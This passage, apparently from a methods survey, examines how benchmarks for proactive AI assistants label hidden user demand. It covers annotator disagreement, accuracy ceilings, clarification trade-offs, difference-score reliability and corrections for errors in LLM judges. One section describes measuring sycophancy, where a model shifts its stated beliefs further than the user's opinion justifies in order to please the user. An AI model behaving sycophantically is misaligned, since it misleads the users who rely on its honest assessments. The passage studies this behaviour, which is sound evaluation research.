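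*PASK* tests each model with three prompts that encourage or discourage intervention to different degrees, and reports the best result. The prompts vary because "needs help" has no natural threshold. The labels reflect someone's decision about how useful a remark must be before an assistant should interrupt. IntentFlow, the model that *PASK* introduces, averaged 84.2% across turns with and without a demand, compared with 80.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. But IntentFlow had trained on about 2,000 other sessions whose annotations people had refined in the same way, so part of its lead may come from having learned these annotators' threshold.

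In *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026), outsiders supply all the labels. The benchmark has 100 recordings of phone and computer use, each with about 32 screenshots, and the tested model must suggest what the user will want to do next. If a friend proposes dinner in a chat, for example, the model might suggest booking a table. Three annotators look at the screenshots and a user profile and write down the intentions they infer. The benchmark keeps every intention that at least two annotators named.

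Each recording comes with three different profiles, so a profile generally can't describe the person who used the device. A housing search is labeled as wanting to buy an expensive home if the profile describes someone wealthy, and as wanting to rent cheaply if it describes a student. The label therefore records what outsiders expect such a person to want. A wealthy woman might be looking for a cheap flat for her son, but nobody can ask the woman in the profile because she isn't a real person.

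Chai and colleagues also gave the test to people, who averaged an F1 score of 93.9%, while the best model reached 56.6%. This shows that the task is feasible and that the models suggest far too much when the user is only browsing. But the human testers were outsiders reproducing the conclusions of other outsiders, so their score doesn't show that they knew what the users wanted.

In *PRISM*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide when to offer help and tested it on ProactiveBench, an existing collection of event records from coding, writing and everyday tasks. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the labels by voting on whether the user needed help and whether the user would accept it. The final label is positive only if both answers are yes.

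Combining whether a user needs help and whether they would accept it into one label loses information. A programmer who is stuck but would refuse a finished file gets the same negative label as one who has almost found the fault but would accept the file. An assistant could do better by offering the first programmer something smaller and by waiting for the second. The acceptance is also hypothetical, because the panel predicts how a user would have reacted to an offer.

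Fu and colleagues checked the panel by asking seven volunteers to label 229 events. The panel agreed with the volunteers' majority 89.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. By the formula above, chance agreement would be about 62%, so this is fairly good evidence that the panel's labels match other people's judgments. But the volunteers, like the panel, were outsiders, and Fu and colleagues describe their task as annotating "intervention needs", so the comparison did little to test acceptance. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that model judges may diverge from what real users would accept.

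### Disagreement that a majority vote can't resolve

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) studies when an AI agent should check with the user before acting, a question on which thoughtful people disagree. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one action the agent is about to take. Three computer science students independently chose whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, two of the three agreed on 70, and all three gave different answers on the remaining seven.

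Pochampally measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of annotators:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Alpha was 0.437 across the four answers and 0.543 when Pochampally merged the three alternatives to acting. The annotators therefore disagreed partly about why the agent should hold back, but they also disagreed a good deal about whether it should.

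Carelessness may account for some of this, but probably not most. In 12 pairs of scenarios, the two versions differ only in the user's instruction. In one pair, the user says "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" in the first version, and in the second asks the agent to review tomorrow's calendar for conflicts and report what it finds. In both, the agent is about to move the meeting. Across the 12 pairs, annotators cast 29 of 36 votes (80.6%) for acting when the instruction requested the action, and 19 of 36 (52.8%) when it didn't.

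Those votes split 19 to 17, probably because people disagree about what an assistant should do, not because annotators made mistakes. Some people think an assistant that finds a clash should fix it, and others think that when the user asks for a report, the assistant should only report. The scenario doesn't specify which view the user holds. The models were much stricter than the annotators about acting without a request, and every model's rate of acting fell by at least 78 percentage points when there was none. A majority of annotators still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 scenarios, so a model that stopped to ask in any of those eight counted as wrong under the label, even where one of the three annotators agreed with it.

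A majority vote corrects careless errors well because they tend to differ from person to person. Suppose the right answer is clear and each of three annotators independently gets it wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least two get the same item wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. So the vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and more annotators would cut it further.

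Now suppose the scenario leaves the answer open, and 60% of careful readers would say "act". Three annotators produce a majority for acting about 65% of the time, and 101 annotators about 98% of the time. The larger vote gives a more stable label, but that label only reflects the more popular reading, which may not be what this user wanted. If 80% of careful readers assume that anyone who pastes a bare error message wants the finished file, a large enough panel will almost always assign d = 4 to user A, who wanted a hint.

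The rule in *PIRA-Bench* can make disagreement between annotators look like an absence of intention. If three annotators each infer a different intention, none gets two votes and the reference set is empty. The benchmark treats an empty set as a recording in which the user wants nothing, so a model that made any of the three suggestions would get a false positive. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that human goals are subjective, and they adopted the rule to reduce individual bias. It does reduce that bias, but it gives users with unclear goals the same label as users with no goal.

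An author can find out which kind of disagreement she has by giving the same annotators the same items some weeks later. Careless answers should change, while differences of principle should mostly remain. She can also add the missing fact. If the annotators agree once they read "this user likes her assistant to fix clashes without asking", the scenario was incomplete and the annotators were not at fault. Pochampally did something similar with models. When a written policy determined whether the agent should act or ask, the three models tested got 97.3% to 100% right, averaged over the two kinds of case. These cases were new and simpler, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result fits the idea that much of the difficulty in the original scenarios comes from information they leave out.

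When annotators really disagree, it is better to publish all their votes than only the majority answer. Pochampally did this and, besides counting how often a model matched the majority, compared how often the model gave each answer with how many annotators gave it. This distinguishes a two-to-one split from a unanimous answer. But a two-to-one split among outsiders does not mean there is a two-thirds probability that the user wanted the action, since all three might share a mistaken idea of what users want.

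### Calculating the hidden value

Some hidden values are hard to judge directly but can be derived from simpler estimates. Suppose a language model gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, then raises its estimate to 70% after the user says she believes it. Her opinion can be evidence, so a sensible listener would give it some weight. The increase could also reflect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users in order to please them. Whether it does depends on how large an increase her opinion justified, and the conversation doesn't include that figure.

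Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) calculate it in *BASIL*, a framework for measuring sycophancy. They use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the claim and E the fact that the user endorses it. The justified probability is

P*(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)].

Here P(H) is the model's estimate before the user spoke. P(E | H) is the probability that the user would endorse the claim if it were true, and P(E | not H) is the probability that she would endorse it if it were false. The difference between the model's new estimate and P*(H | E) is the part of the change that the evidence doesn't justify.

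Suppose the user would endorse a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 40% of the time. Then P* = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28) = 0.39. The user's opinion justified a rise from 30% to 39%, but the model moved to 70%, which is 31 percentage points too far. If the user is instead an expert who would endorse a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time, P* = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79, and the same move to 70% is too small. The two cases can have identical wording and answers but get opposite labels, because the labels depend on an estimate of the user's reliability.

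The change from 30% to 70% is right if the user is about 5.4 times as likely to endorse the claim when it is true as when it is false. If the ratio is lower, the model went too far, and if it is higher, the model didn't go far enough. The label is therefore uncertain whenever it is unclear whether the ratio is above or below 5.4.

The approach needs no answer key because the estimates in the formula can come from the model being tested, so it can be used for questions whose answers nobody knows. However, the calculation tests only whether the model's revised estimate fits its other stated beliefs, which may be wrong. For example, a model that greatly overrates its users will report a high ratio, and its deference will then count as justified under the formula.

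It also assumes that the stated percentages reflect how the model treats the evidence, and that the first estimate didn't already take the user's view into account. A large difference from P* need not be sycophancy, because a model that is bad at handling probabilities will miss P* whoever supplies the evidence. An author could separate the two by presenting the same opinion as coming from someone other than the user and checking whether the model's estimate moves less.

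The formula can also be wrong. *PRISM* uses one to decide when an assistant should offer help, based on the estimated probability of need, n, and the penalties for a false alarm and a missed opportunity. If the penalties are equal, the assistant in the main text offers help when the probability of acceptance is at least 1 / (1 + n). This threshold falls as need rises, as it should. But according to an appendix, the reported results for one of the summary scores used n / (1 + n), which rises with need. The error appears to come from inverting a ratio when rewriting the rule in terms of odds. For a user with a 10% chance of needing help, the assistant must be 91% sure of acceptance under the first formula but only 9% sure under the second.

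## When the text does not determine the label

A reader who isn't told the user's demand (d) has only the message and the reply (X), no matter how the benchmark's author obtained d. How often such a reader can assign the right label depends on how much X reveals about d.

### The accuracy ceiling

For a given text x, each possible label y has a probability P(Y = y | X = x), which is the share of items with that text whose reference label is y. A reader who answers y is right with that probability, so the best answer is the most probable label. Averaging over all the texts gives

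accuracy ceiling = E[max_y P(Y = y | X)].

Here max_y takes the largest probability for each text, and E averages over texts, weighted by how often they occur. A reader can beat the ceiling on a small test by luck, but not in expectation.

Suppose 1,000 users bring an error to the coding assistant, which always returns the finished file (s = 4). In 400 exchanges the user states how much help they want, so a careful reader gets all 400 labels right. In the other 600 the user pastes the same error message and nothing else. Of these 600 users, 70% wanted a hint, like user A, and the rest wanted the finished file, like user B. A reader does best by answering "overhelps" for all 600, which is right for 420 of them. The ceiling on accuracy is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82.

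A reader who answered "overhelps" for a random 70% of the identical exchanges, to match the true share, would be right on only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them, which is worse than the best strategy. But the best strategy also has a drawback, because it is wrong about all 180 users who wanted the file and about no one else.

A high ceiling doesn't mean that the text reveals what users want. If 95% of the 600 had wanted a hint, a reader could score 95% on their messages without learning anything about any of them. A useful comparison is the score of a reader who always gives the most common label. Suppose 200 of the 400 users who stated a preference asked for a hint. Then 620 of the 1,000 labels are "overhelps", so this reader would score 0.62 without opening the log. The text raises this to 0.82, and the whole gain comes from the 400 users who said what they wanted.

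### More processing and outside knowledge

A judge that reasons for longer, writes a summary first or takes a vote among five models still starts from the same message. The data-processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that processing the message cannot add information about this user's demand if the message is the judge's only source of information about it. Better processing can still help a great deal, because readers often miss what a text does reveal. Learning more than the message contains requires new evidence, such as the user's earlier conversations or her answer to a question, which is why some experiments give a judge more material and not just a better prompt.

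Outside knowledge does not violate the inequality. A model trained on many conversations may have learned that people who paste a bare error message usually want a hint. This knowledge improves its guess about typical users but doesn't determine whether this particular user is A or B.

The guess can also become less accurate when the users change. Suppose that in another population only 40% of the 600 want a hint. The same rule now scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, while the opposite guess would score 0.76, the highest score possible there. The judge's score fell by 18 percentage points even though it interpreted the messages equally well in both populations. Since the messages are identical in the two populations, it could not have detected the difference from the text.

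In practice the ceiling is hard to calculate. Real messages rarely repeat word for word, so an author can't count the labels that go with each text. A judge's low score doesn't establish the ceiling either, because the judge may have missed evidence in the text. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to tell whether the text lacks evidence or the judge read it poorly.

### Correct predictions without evidence

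One approach is to check whether the text contains enough to justify the label. *EVIDIAL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this for benchmarks in which a model reads an interview and predicts symptoms of depression. The reference labels come from clinical questionnaires, whose scores can reflect information missing from the transcript. For example, if the questionnaire records no sleep problems and the model predicts none, the benchmark counts the prediction as correct even if the interview never covered sleep.

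The material consists of 2,744 cells, each pairing one of 343 participants with one symptom. Xu and colleagues classified the evidence in each cell as absent, partial, conflicting or sufficient. A statement counts as evidence only if it is about the participant, falls in the period the questionnaire covers, bears on the relevant parts of the symptom, and isn't taken back later. "My mother can't sleep at all" is about the wrong person, and a remark about insomnia in college is about the wrong time. "I haven't been sleeping well this week" counts, unless the participant then says they meant last month. One suitable complaint can show that a symptom is present, but showing its absence requires evidence on all its relevant parts. A participant who doesn't mention a symptom hasn't denied having it, even though the label can be negative in both cases.

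Three language models judged whether the evidence for each cell was sufficient, and a statistical model combined their votes. By this reference, 82.8% of the cells lacked sufficient evidence, but the figure depends heavily on the source. Evidence was sufficient in 74.1% of cells from a set of Chinese psychiatric interviews, but in only 1.9% of cells from a set of English interviews about distress, which supplied 79% of all cells. A language model had also reformatted the English transcripts, which may have removed some evidence, and nobody independently verified that the transcripts kept their clinical meaning.

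Xu and colleagues then had three lightweight models predict the labels of 87 cells under four prompting methods. When asked directly, each model got 52 right. All three were right on the same 42 cells, but only eight of these had sufficient evidence for the label. Another six had sufficient evidence against it, so a model that followed the text would have been marked wrong on them.

These results would be less convincing if they rested on model judges alone. When the researchers altered transcripts in known ways, no judge recognised the resulting state of the evidence in more than about a third of cases for any kind of alteration, while people did so in 80% to 92% of cases. Two annotators therefore labelled 120 cells independently, without seeing the automated verdicts, and a third person settled their disagreements. By this human reference, an average of 79.1% of the predictions that matched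 the label lacked support in the dialogue, compared with 81.8% by the automated reference.

The finding undermines the idea that high accuracy shows a model can assess patients from what they say. The unsupported share among correct predictions is close to the share of all cells that lack sufficient evidence, which is roughly what one would expect if having the evidence made little difference to whether a model was right. However, the 87 cells may not have the same mix as the full collection. An unsupported prediction can still be right, and the finding doesn't imply that the clinical labels are wrong. Nor is 79.1% an accuracy ceiling, because insufficient evidence can still make one label more likely.

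Changing the prompt did little to help. Requiring a decisive quotation from the patient left the rate of unsupported correct predictions about the same. Telling the models to abstain when the context was insufficient lowered the rate, but they then answered only 34.5% to 67.8% of the cells, and at least 69.2% of their remaining correct predictions lacked support. This fits the data-processing inequality, since a prompt can't add information about a patient's sleep to an interview that didn't discuss it.

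### Evidence in the voice

A transcript also omits how people spoke, which may be the only sign of what they want. *Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) presents 480 scenarios in which a simulated user asks for something, such as a cheap flight, but doesn't at first mention three other needs. The assistant can ask questions, recommend one of 11 options, or confirm one. It succeeds if it ends with the option that fits best.

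Each scenario has two versions. In one, the user states an unmet need, as in "That could work, though I'd prefer to travel during the day." In the other, she says only "That could work..." in a hesitant voice, though she still rejects an option in words if it violates her most important need. Liu and colleagues varied what the assistant received, including a note on whether the current recommendation had left a need unresolved, which they call the state. The success rates below are averages for two models that can process audio.

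| What the assistant received | Need expressed by tone of voice | Need stated in words |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.3% | 52.3% |
| Transcript and audio | 15.1% | 49.8% |
| Transcript and the state inferred from audio | 39.6% | 51.1% |
| Transcript and the true state | 40.5% | 50.0% |

Supplying the true state nearly tripled the success rate when the need was missing from the words, and made no clear difference when it was included. The pattern was similar but weaker for five text-only models. Supplying the true state raised their average success rate from 26.9% to 63.7% when the need was only in the voice, and from 66.4% to 72.7% when it was in the words.

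The audio by itself barely helped the models, even though it contained the missing information. People recovered the intended state from 92% of a sample of clips, and one of the two models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, from 85%. The models did much better when they first wrote down the state they had inferred and then acted on that note. The note can't have contained anything about the user that the audio and transcript lacked, so the models must have performed far below the best possible level when they worked directly from the recording.

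Some of this improvement may have come from the extra step of thinking about the user's reaction rather than from the voice, because Liu and colleagues did not have the models infer the state from the transcript alone. The speech was also synthetic, with a delivery chosen to express the state, and real voices are probably harder to interpret.

The ceiling therefore depends on the evidence supplied and is not fixed by the task. A judge that reads only the transcript of a spoken conversation may have a lower ceiling than the assistant that heard the conversation, and may mark the assistant's sensible response to a hesitant voice as a mistake.

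### What an hour of interview leaves out

*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested a version of the idea that any user would become predictable with enough text about them. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each on subjects such as their fears, values, relationships and how they make decisions. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

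GPT-5 scored 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Choosing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%. The transcripts therefore made almost no difference, either because they lacked the relevant information or because GPT-5 failed to use it.

To find out which, Su and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the transcripts. In the blind audit, which covered 782 combinations of participant and multiple-choice question, the model received the transcript and the question but not the participant's answer or GPT-5's prediction. It found relevant evidence in 52% of the combinations, but an explicit statement about the kind of situation in question in only nine combinations. Where there was evidence, it favoured the participant's actual answer 35% of the time. Picking the most common answer instead would have been right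 in 48.3% of the same cases.

An informed auditor also saw the participant's answer and the prediction. For 85% of GPT-5's 453 errors on these questions, it found nothing in the transcript to distinguish the participant's choice from the alternatives. This figure is easier to doubt because the auditor could see whether each prediction was correct. It found such evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions but only 15% of wrong ones. By the blind audit's classification, GPT-5 was right about as often with evidence (43.1%) as without it (41.0%), so the informed auditor probably found some of its evidence with hindsight.

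A second auditor, from a different model family, reached similar conclusions, but no person checked either set of labels. An unusually perceptive reader might find information in the transcripts that both auditors missed. The result is decent evidence that general self-description poorly predicts particular choices, but it does not prove that accuracy cannot exceed 40%.

The transcripts contained some information about the participants. Given two guesses, GPT-5 identified people's self-reported Myers-Briggs personality type 32.6% of the time, and adding the interviewer's follow-up questions raised this to 54.3%. But a transcript can show that someone cares about both honesty and harmony without showing which they would sacrifice if the two conflicted.

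Participants' hidden positions may also not have been fully settled. The questions included five pairs that each posed the same trade-off in two ways, and participants took the same position on both only about a third of the time. Their answers probably depended partly on the wording.

### Showing that a hidden value is recoverable

An author can also build a reader that recovers the hidden value from visible evidence. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated marketplace in which an AI agent runs a shop. Demand for each product category in each country is hidden, but the agent can consult public signals, including search trends and a festival calendar.

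Pan and colleagues wrote several estimators and measured how closely each one's estimates tracked the hidden demand. Their measure, ρ, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relationship and −1 for a complete reversal.

| Basis of the estimate | ρ |
|---|---|
| The hidden demand itself | 1.000 |
| Public evidence | 0.972 |
| Public evidence reduced to three levels | 0.963 |
| Country averages | 0.260 |
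| No evidence | 0.000 |
| Fabricated evidence | −0.039 |
| Public evidence interpreted in reverse | −0.972 |

The estimator that used public evidence also identified the strongest country for a category in 93.3% of cases, compared with 13.3% without evidence. So if an agent badly misjudges demand in this marketplace, a lack of public evidence is unlikely to be the reason. The control with fabricated evidence shows that having some numbers to work with is not enough.

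The figure is high partly because Pan and colleagues processed the search-trend data so that it would correlate with the hidden demand. This is reasonable in a simulation that tests whether agents can use evidence, but the figure doesn't show that a real seller could estimate demand so well.

The hidden quantity is also market demand, not one user's wishes. Differences between individual buyers largely average out in a country's total, so public evidence can reveal the total without revealing what each buyer wants. In the error-message example, even if user data showed that exactly 70% of users want a hint, the ceiling would still be 0.82.

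The method could still work for user demand. A scripted benchmark's designer could list the words or earlier events that should reveal d in each item, build an estimator that uses only those, and report how often it recovers d. If it rarely does, a low score for the tested assistant is weak evidence about its ability to understand users.

### What the assistant should do when it can't tell

A judge who labels a finished exchange has to accept the evidence as it is, but an assistant can often ask for more. Whether it should do so depends on the costs. Let p be the probability of the user's most likely demand, w the cost of acting on the wrong one, and c the cost of asking. If the user gives a clear answer, asking is better than guessing when

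c < (1 − p) × w.

Given only the error message, the assistant's guess has probability p = 0.7 of being right. If a wrong guess wastes ten minutes, guessing wastes three minutes of the user's time on average, so a question that takes 20 seconds to answer is well worth asking. If p were 0.99, guessing would waste only six seconds on average, and the assistant should guess without asking.

Sometimes the assistant can hedge or offer options without waiting for an answer. It might explain the fault and offer to write the corrected file, which gives A most of what she wanted but means B has to send one more message. Or it might include both a hint and the file, though this would be worse for A, who would then have seen the solution.

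When a model asks questions matters, as well as how often it asks. In a smaller experiment with 48 scenarios, Liu and colleagues gave text models false information about whether the simulated user's needs were resolved. The models asked questions at about the same rate as when the information was true, but succeeded in only 35.4% to 53.3% of dialogues, compared with 68.1%. The highest success rate with false information came from always telling the model that a need was unresolved. This was better than giving it no information (34.8%), but much worse than telling it which recommendations had failed.

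A benchmark with one hidden label per item can penalise these sensible responses. Suppose it scores only the first reply and accepts any help level within one step of the user's demand. An explanation (s = 2) is too little for B, and the corrected lines (s = 3) are too much for A, so no level suits both. An assistant that gives everyone a hint passes on 70% of the 600 ambiguous exchanges. An assistant that asks "Do you want a hint or the whole fix?" has not yet helped, so it may pass on none of them, even though every user could have had the right reply one turn later. Developers who trained on this score would teach the assistant to stop asking.

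The one-sided label "overhelps" has the opposite fault, because the assistant would lose no marks for asking the same question of the 400 users who had already said what they wanted.

*FinInteract* (2026) shows how much the choice of label can matter. Each of its ambiguous financial questions has a default answer and an answer to what the user actually meant. When GPT-4o worked from retrieved documents, the same outputs scored 37.0% against the default answers and 12.1% against the intended ones. When GPT-5 could interact with the user, it scored 12.1% against the default answers and 20.2% against the intended ones. The models differ, so these figures don't measure the effect of asking, but they do show that a benchmark with only the default answers would mark GPT-5 down for finding out what the user meant. Such a benchmark would be easy to create by accident, because annotators who saw only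 the question and the source passage recorded the default reading as correct 66% of the time.

Several recent benchmarks score what happens after the question. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a simulated user has one hidden meaning in mind and says whether the assistant's answer matches it. If it doesn't and the assistant has clarifications left, the user adds a sentence to steer the assistant, so a wrong first guess isn't final. But the verdict can only be yes or no, and it is unclear how the simulated user should judge an answer that covers two readings.

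In *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), each question and each proposed solution uses up some of the user's limited patience, and a program checks the proposals. This discourages needless questions, but the benchmark's designer has to decide how patient users are, which is another hidden value. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) evaluates the whole sequence of decisions about whether to answer, ask, ask again or commit. This suits the problem better than judging a question in isolation, since the same question may be useful at the start of a conversation and irritating after three others.

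*Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) starts from 518 detailed queries and removes constraints such as the period or the region. The system sees only the vague version and asks for what it needs. The benchmark scores it by how useful the answers are for the search that follows, which is fairer than comparing its question with a single correct question. But the benchmark deliberately selects queries where clarification should help, so it can't show whether a system asks too often.

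An author who must score a single reply can still avoid most of the penalty by marking the items that leave the demand open. On the 600 bare error messages, she would accept a clarifying question or an offer of options. On the other 400, she would require the help the user requested. An assistant could then score well only by noticing whether the user had said what they wanted. The author would have to decide which items are open without using her knowledge of d, for example by asking people who have seen only the message.

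## How errors in the hidden value change scores and rankings

Authors will sometimes misestimate demand, but the error changes the label only if it moves the mismatch, m = s − d, across the threshold of 2. The same is true when a scripted message drifts from its instructions.

### Errors near the threshold

Now suppose demand can take any value on the scale, as an average of several annotators' ratings can. A user's true demand is 1.5, between a hint and an explanation, and the assistant returns the finished file, so the true mismatch is 2.5. The errors in the author's estimates of d are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label flips if the error lowers the estimated mismatch by more than 0.5, which has a probability of about 0.31.

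The probability depends only on how far the true mismatch lies from the cut at 2.

| True mismatch | Distance from the cut | Probability that the label flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 or 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 1.5 or 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 or 3 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.02 |

Suppose a benchmark has 300 replies that are 0.5 standard deviations from the cut, 300 that are 1 away and 400 that are 2 away. The author should expect about 93, 48 and 9 wrong labels respectively, so the 30% of replies closest to the cut produce over 60% of the errors. If she can check only some labels, she should start with those near the cut. She sees only the estimated mismatch, but it is still a reasonable guide to which labels are doubtful. Using the average of four independent ratings instead of a single rating would halve the standard deviation and reduce the expected number of wrong labels from about 150 to about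 55.

The remaining errors need not cancel out in the total. Suppose 100 replies have a true mismatch of 2.5 and 900 have a true mismatch of 1, so the true rate of overhelping is 10%. If the errors in d average zero with a standard deviation of 1, about 31 of the 100 lose the label they should have, and about 143 of the 900 gain one they shouldn't. The measured rate is then 21%, about double the true rate, because far more replies lie below the cut than above it. Adding more replies of the same kind would make the author more confident in this figure without correcting it.

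The average mismatch doesn't have this problem. It stays close to its true value of 1.15 because positive and negative errors cancel when there is no threshold. But too little help for one user also offsets too much for another, so it is better to report the average alongside the rate than to replace the rate with it.

### The mismatch as a difference score

Psychologists have long argued about scores that subtract one measurement from another. Much of the argument concerns reliability, which they express as the share of the variation in a score that comes from true differences and not from error. If s and d have equal variances and uncorrelated errors, then

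reliability of s − d = (mean of the two reliabilities − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the correlation between the measured values of s and d. With reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

The difference between s and d has a reliability lower than 0.8. Suppose each measure has a variance of 1, of which 0.2 is error. Subtraction removes part of what s and d have in common, so the difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. But the two errors are unrelated, so their variances add up to 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for true differences.

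At a correlation of 0.7, the reliability would be only 0.33. The correlation is high when an assistant gives more help to users who want more. A benchmark may therefore measure mismatches least reliably for the assistants that adapt best, because there is less true mismatch to detect, even though the errors are no larger.

Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, made the classic case against such scores. They wrote mainly about gains between two tests, but extended the argument to any difference between two variables. Besides the problem of error, they objected to the fixed weights, because there is little reason to assume in advance that the best index of a construct is exactly one measure minus the other. In the example, the step from a hint to an explanation changes m by the same amount as the step from corrected lines to a finished file, though users may mind one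 more than the other. Cronbach and Furby usually preferred to analyse the two variables separately.

In *Ten Difference Score Myths*, Jeffrey Edwards (2001) agreed and argued that adequate reliability wouldn't remove the other problems. He also rejected two apparent solutions. One is to sort the differences into categories, as the "overhelps" label does. If a researcher splits normally distributed differences into three equal groups, the groups explain about 26% less variance than the original differences, and the loss of statistical power is like discarding 28% of the sample.

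The other option is to ask people for the difference directly. Edwards reanalysed a survey in which people reported how much they had of 13 features of a job, how much they wanted, and how far the two differed. If people had found the difference by subtracting, their first two answers should have predicted the third almost perfectly. For the median feature, those two answers explained 28% of the variation in the third. A user's answer to "Did you get too much help?" may therefore measure something other than s − d.

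Williams and Zimmerman (1996) defended difference scores in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, pointing out that the usual formula assumes equal variances, which is close to the worst case. If an assistant nearly always writes the finished file, for instance, s hardly varies and the mismatch is almost as reliable as the estimate of d. If the standard deviation of s is one fifth that of d, the reliability in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.75.

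They also argued that errors in the two measurements are often positively correlated, in which case subtraction removes some of the error. This could happen if one judge estimates both s and d from the same conversation and rates both too high. With an error correlation of 0.5 and the same true values, the reliability would again be 0.75. But a judge who underestimates what the user wanted might also overestimate how much the reply helped, which would make the correlation negative. At −0.5, the reliability would fall to 0.5. An author who uses one judge for both measurements should check whether the errors are positively or negatively correlated.

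How reliable a score needs to be also depends on its purpose. *Unreliable Yet Still Replicable* argues that low reliability is a problem for comparing individuals within a group, but not necessarily for comparing groups. By the same reasoning, a mismatch with a reliability of 0.6 is a poor basis for judging a single reply but may be good enough to compare two assistants' averages over thousands of replies. This is a good reason to use the average mismatch, but it doesn't apply to the rate of overhelping, because the threshold turns random errors in d into a bias.

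### How unequal errors reverse a ranking

The effect of wrong labels on a rate depends on two quantities. Sensitivity is the share of truly overhelping replies that receive the label "overhelps", and specificity is the share of the other replies that don't receive it. They give

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

The formula applies whether the label comes from an estimated demand or directly from a judge. For example, two assistants may have the same sensitivity but different specificity.

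| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of overhelping | 20% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Overhelping replies with the right label | 16% | 12% |
| Other replies with the wrong label | 8% | 17% |
| Observed rate | 24% | 29% |

System B overhelps less often, but the benchmark ranks it as worse. A larger test set would not correct the ranking, because the formula gives the rates that the benchmark would measure with unlimited data.

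The specificities can differ even if the author estimates demand equally well for both systems. With the normal error from before, 10% of acceptable replies get the wrong label if their true mismatch is 0.72, and 20% do if it is 1.16. System B's acceptable replies might give slightly more help than its users want, which would put them closer to the threshold and cause more of them to be mislabeled.

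Both observed rates are also too high. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the observed rate exceeds the true rate whenever the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − specificity − sensitivity). That threshold is 33% for System A and 50% for System B. A benchmark that measures a fairly rare behaviour will therefore tend to overstate its rate unless specificity is very high.

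### Correcting the rates

If the author knows the sensitivity and specificity, she can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges. For System A it gives (0.24 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 20%, and for System B (0.29 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 15%, which restores the correct order.

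In practice the author has to estimate the error rates from a calibration sample, a set of replies for which she has both the ordinary labels and labels she trusts. A sample built for one system may give the wrong error rates for another. If she applies System A's error rates to both systems, System A still comes out at 20%, but System B comes out at (0.29 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 27%. The ranking remains reversed, and the gap grows from 5 to 7 percentage points. When she uses the same error rates for both systems, the correction divides the observed gap by a single number, here 0.7. As long as that number is positive, the correction can't change which system ranks higher.

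Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two models answered multiple-choice biology questions, and a judge model, Mistral Large, read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. According to the answer key, Gemma 3 was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 71.8%. But the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma's, so its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

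Fiedler could detect the reversal because the questions had an answer key. Studies of overhelping usually have no such key, so the same mistake could go unnoticed. It can also occur when the judge's error rates look similar for both models. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost level, and the data were consistent with the judge assessing both equally well. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

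Using separate error rates removes this bias but can leave much uncertainty. On the biology questions, the interval for the gap ran from 64 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags correct and incorrect answers equally often. For Gemma it was only 0.09, so the division greatly magnified small errors in the estimates.

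A small calibration sample can make a corrected rate unreliable even when the test is good. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Jessie Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV, a rate of 5.3%. The specificity estimate came from 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. The correction lowered the rate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. One more false positive among the 32 would have made the corrected rate negative. Similarly, in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity estimate for one catalogue came from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

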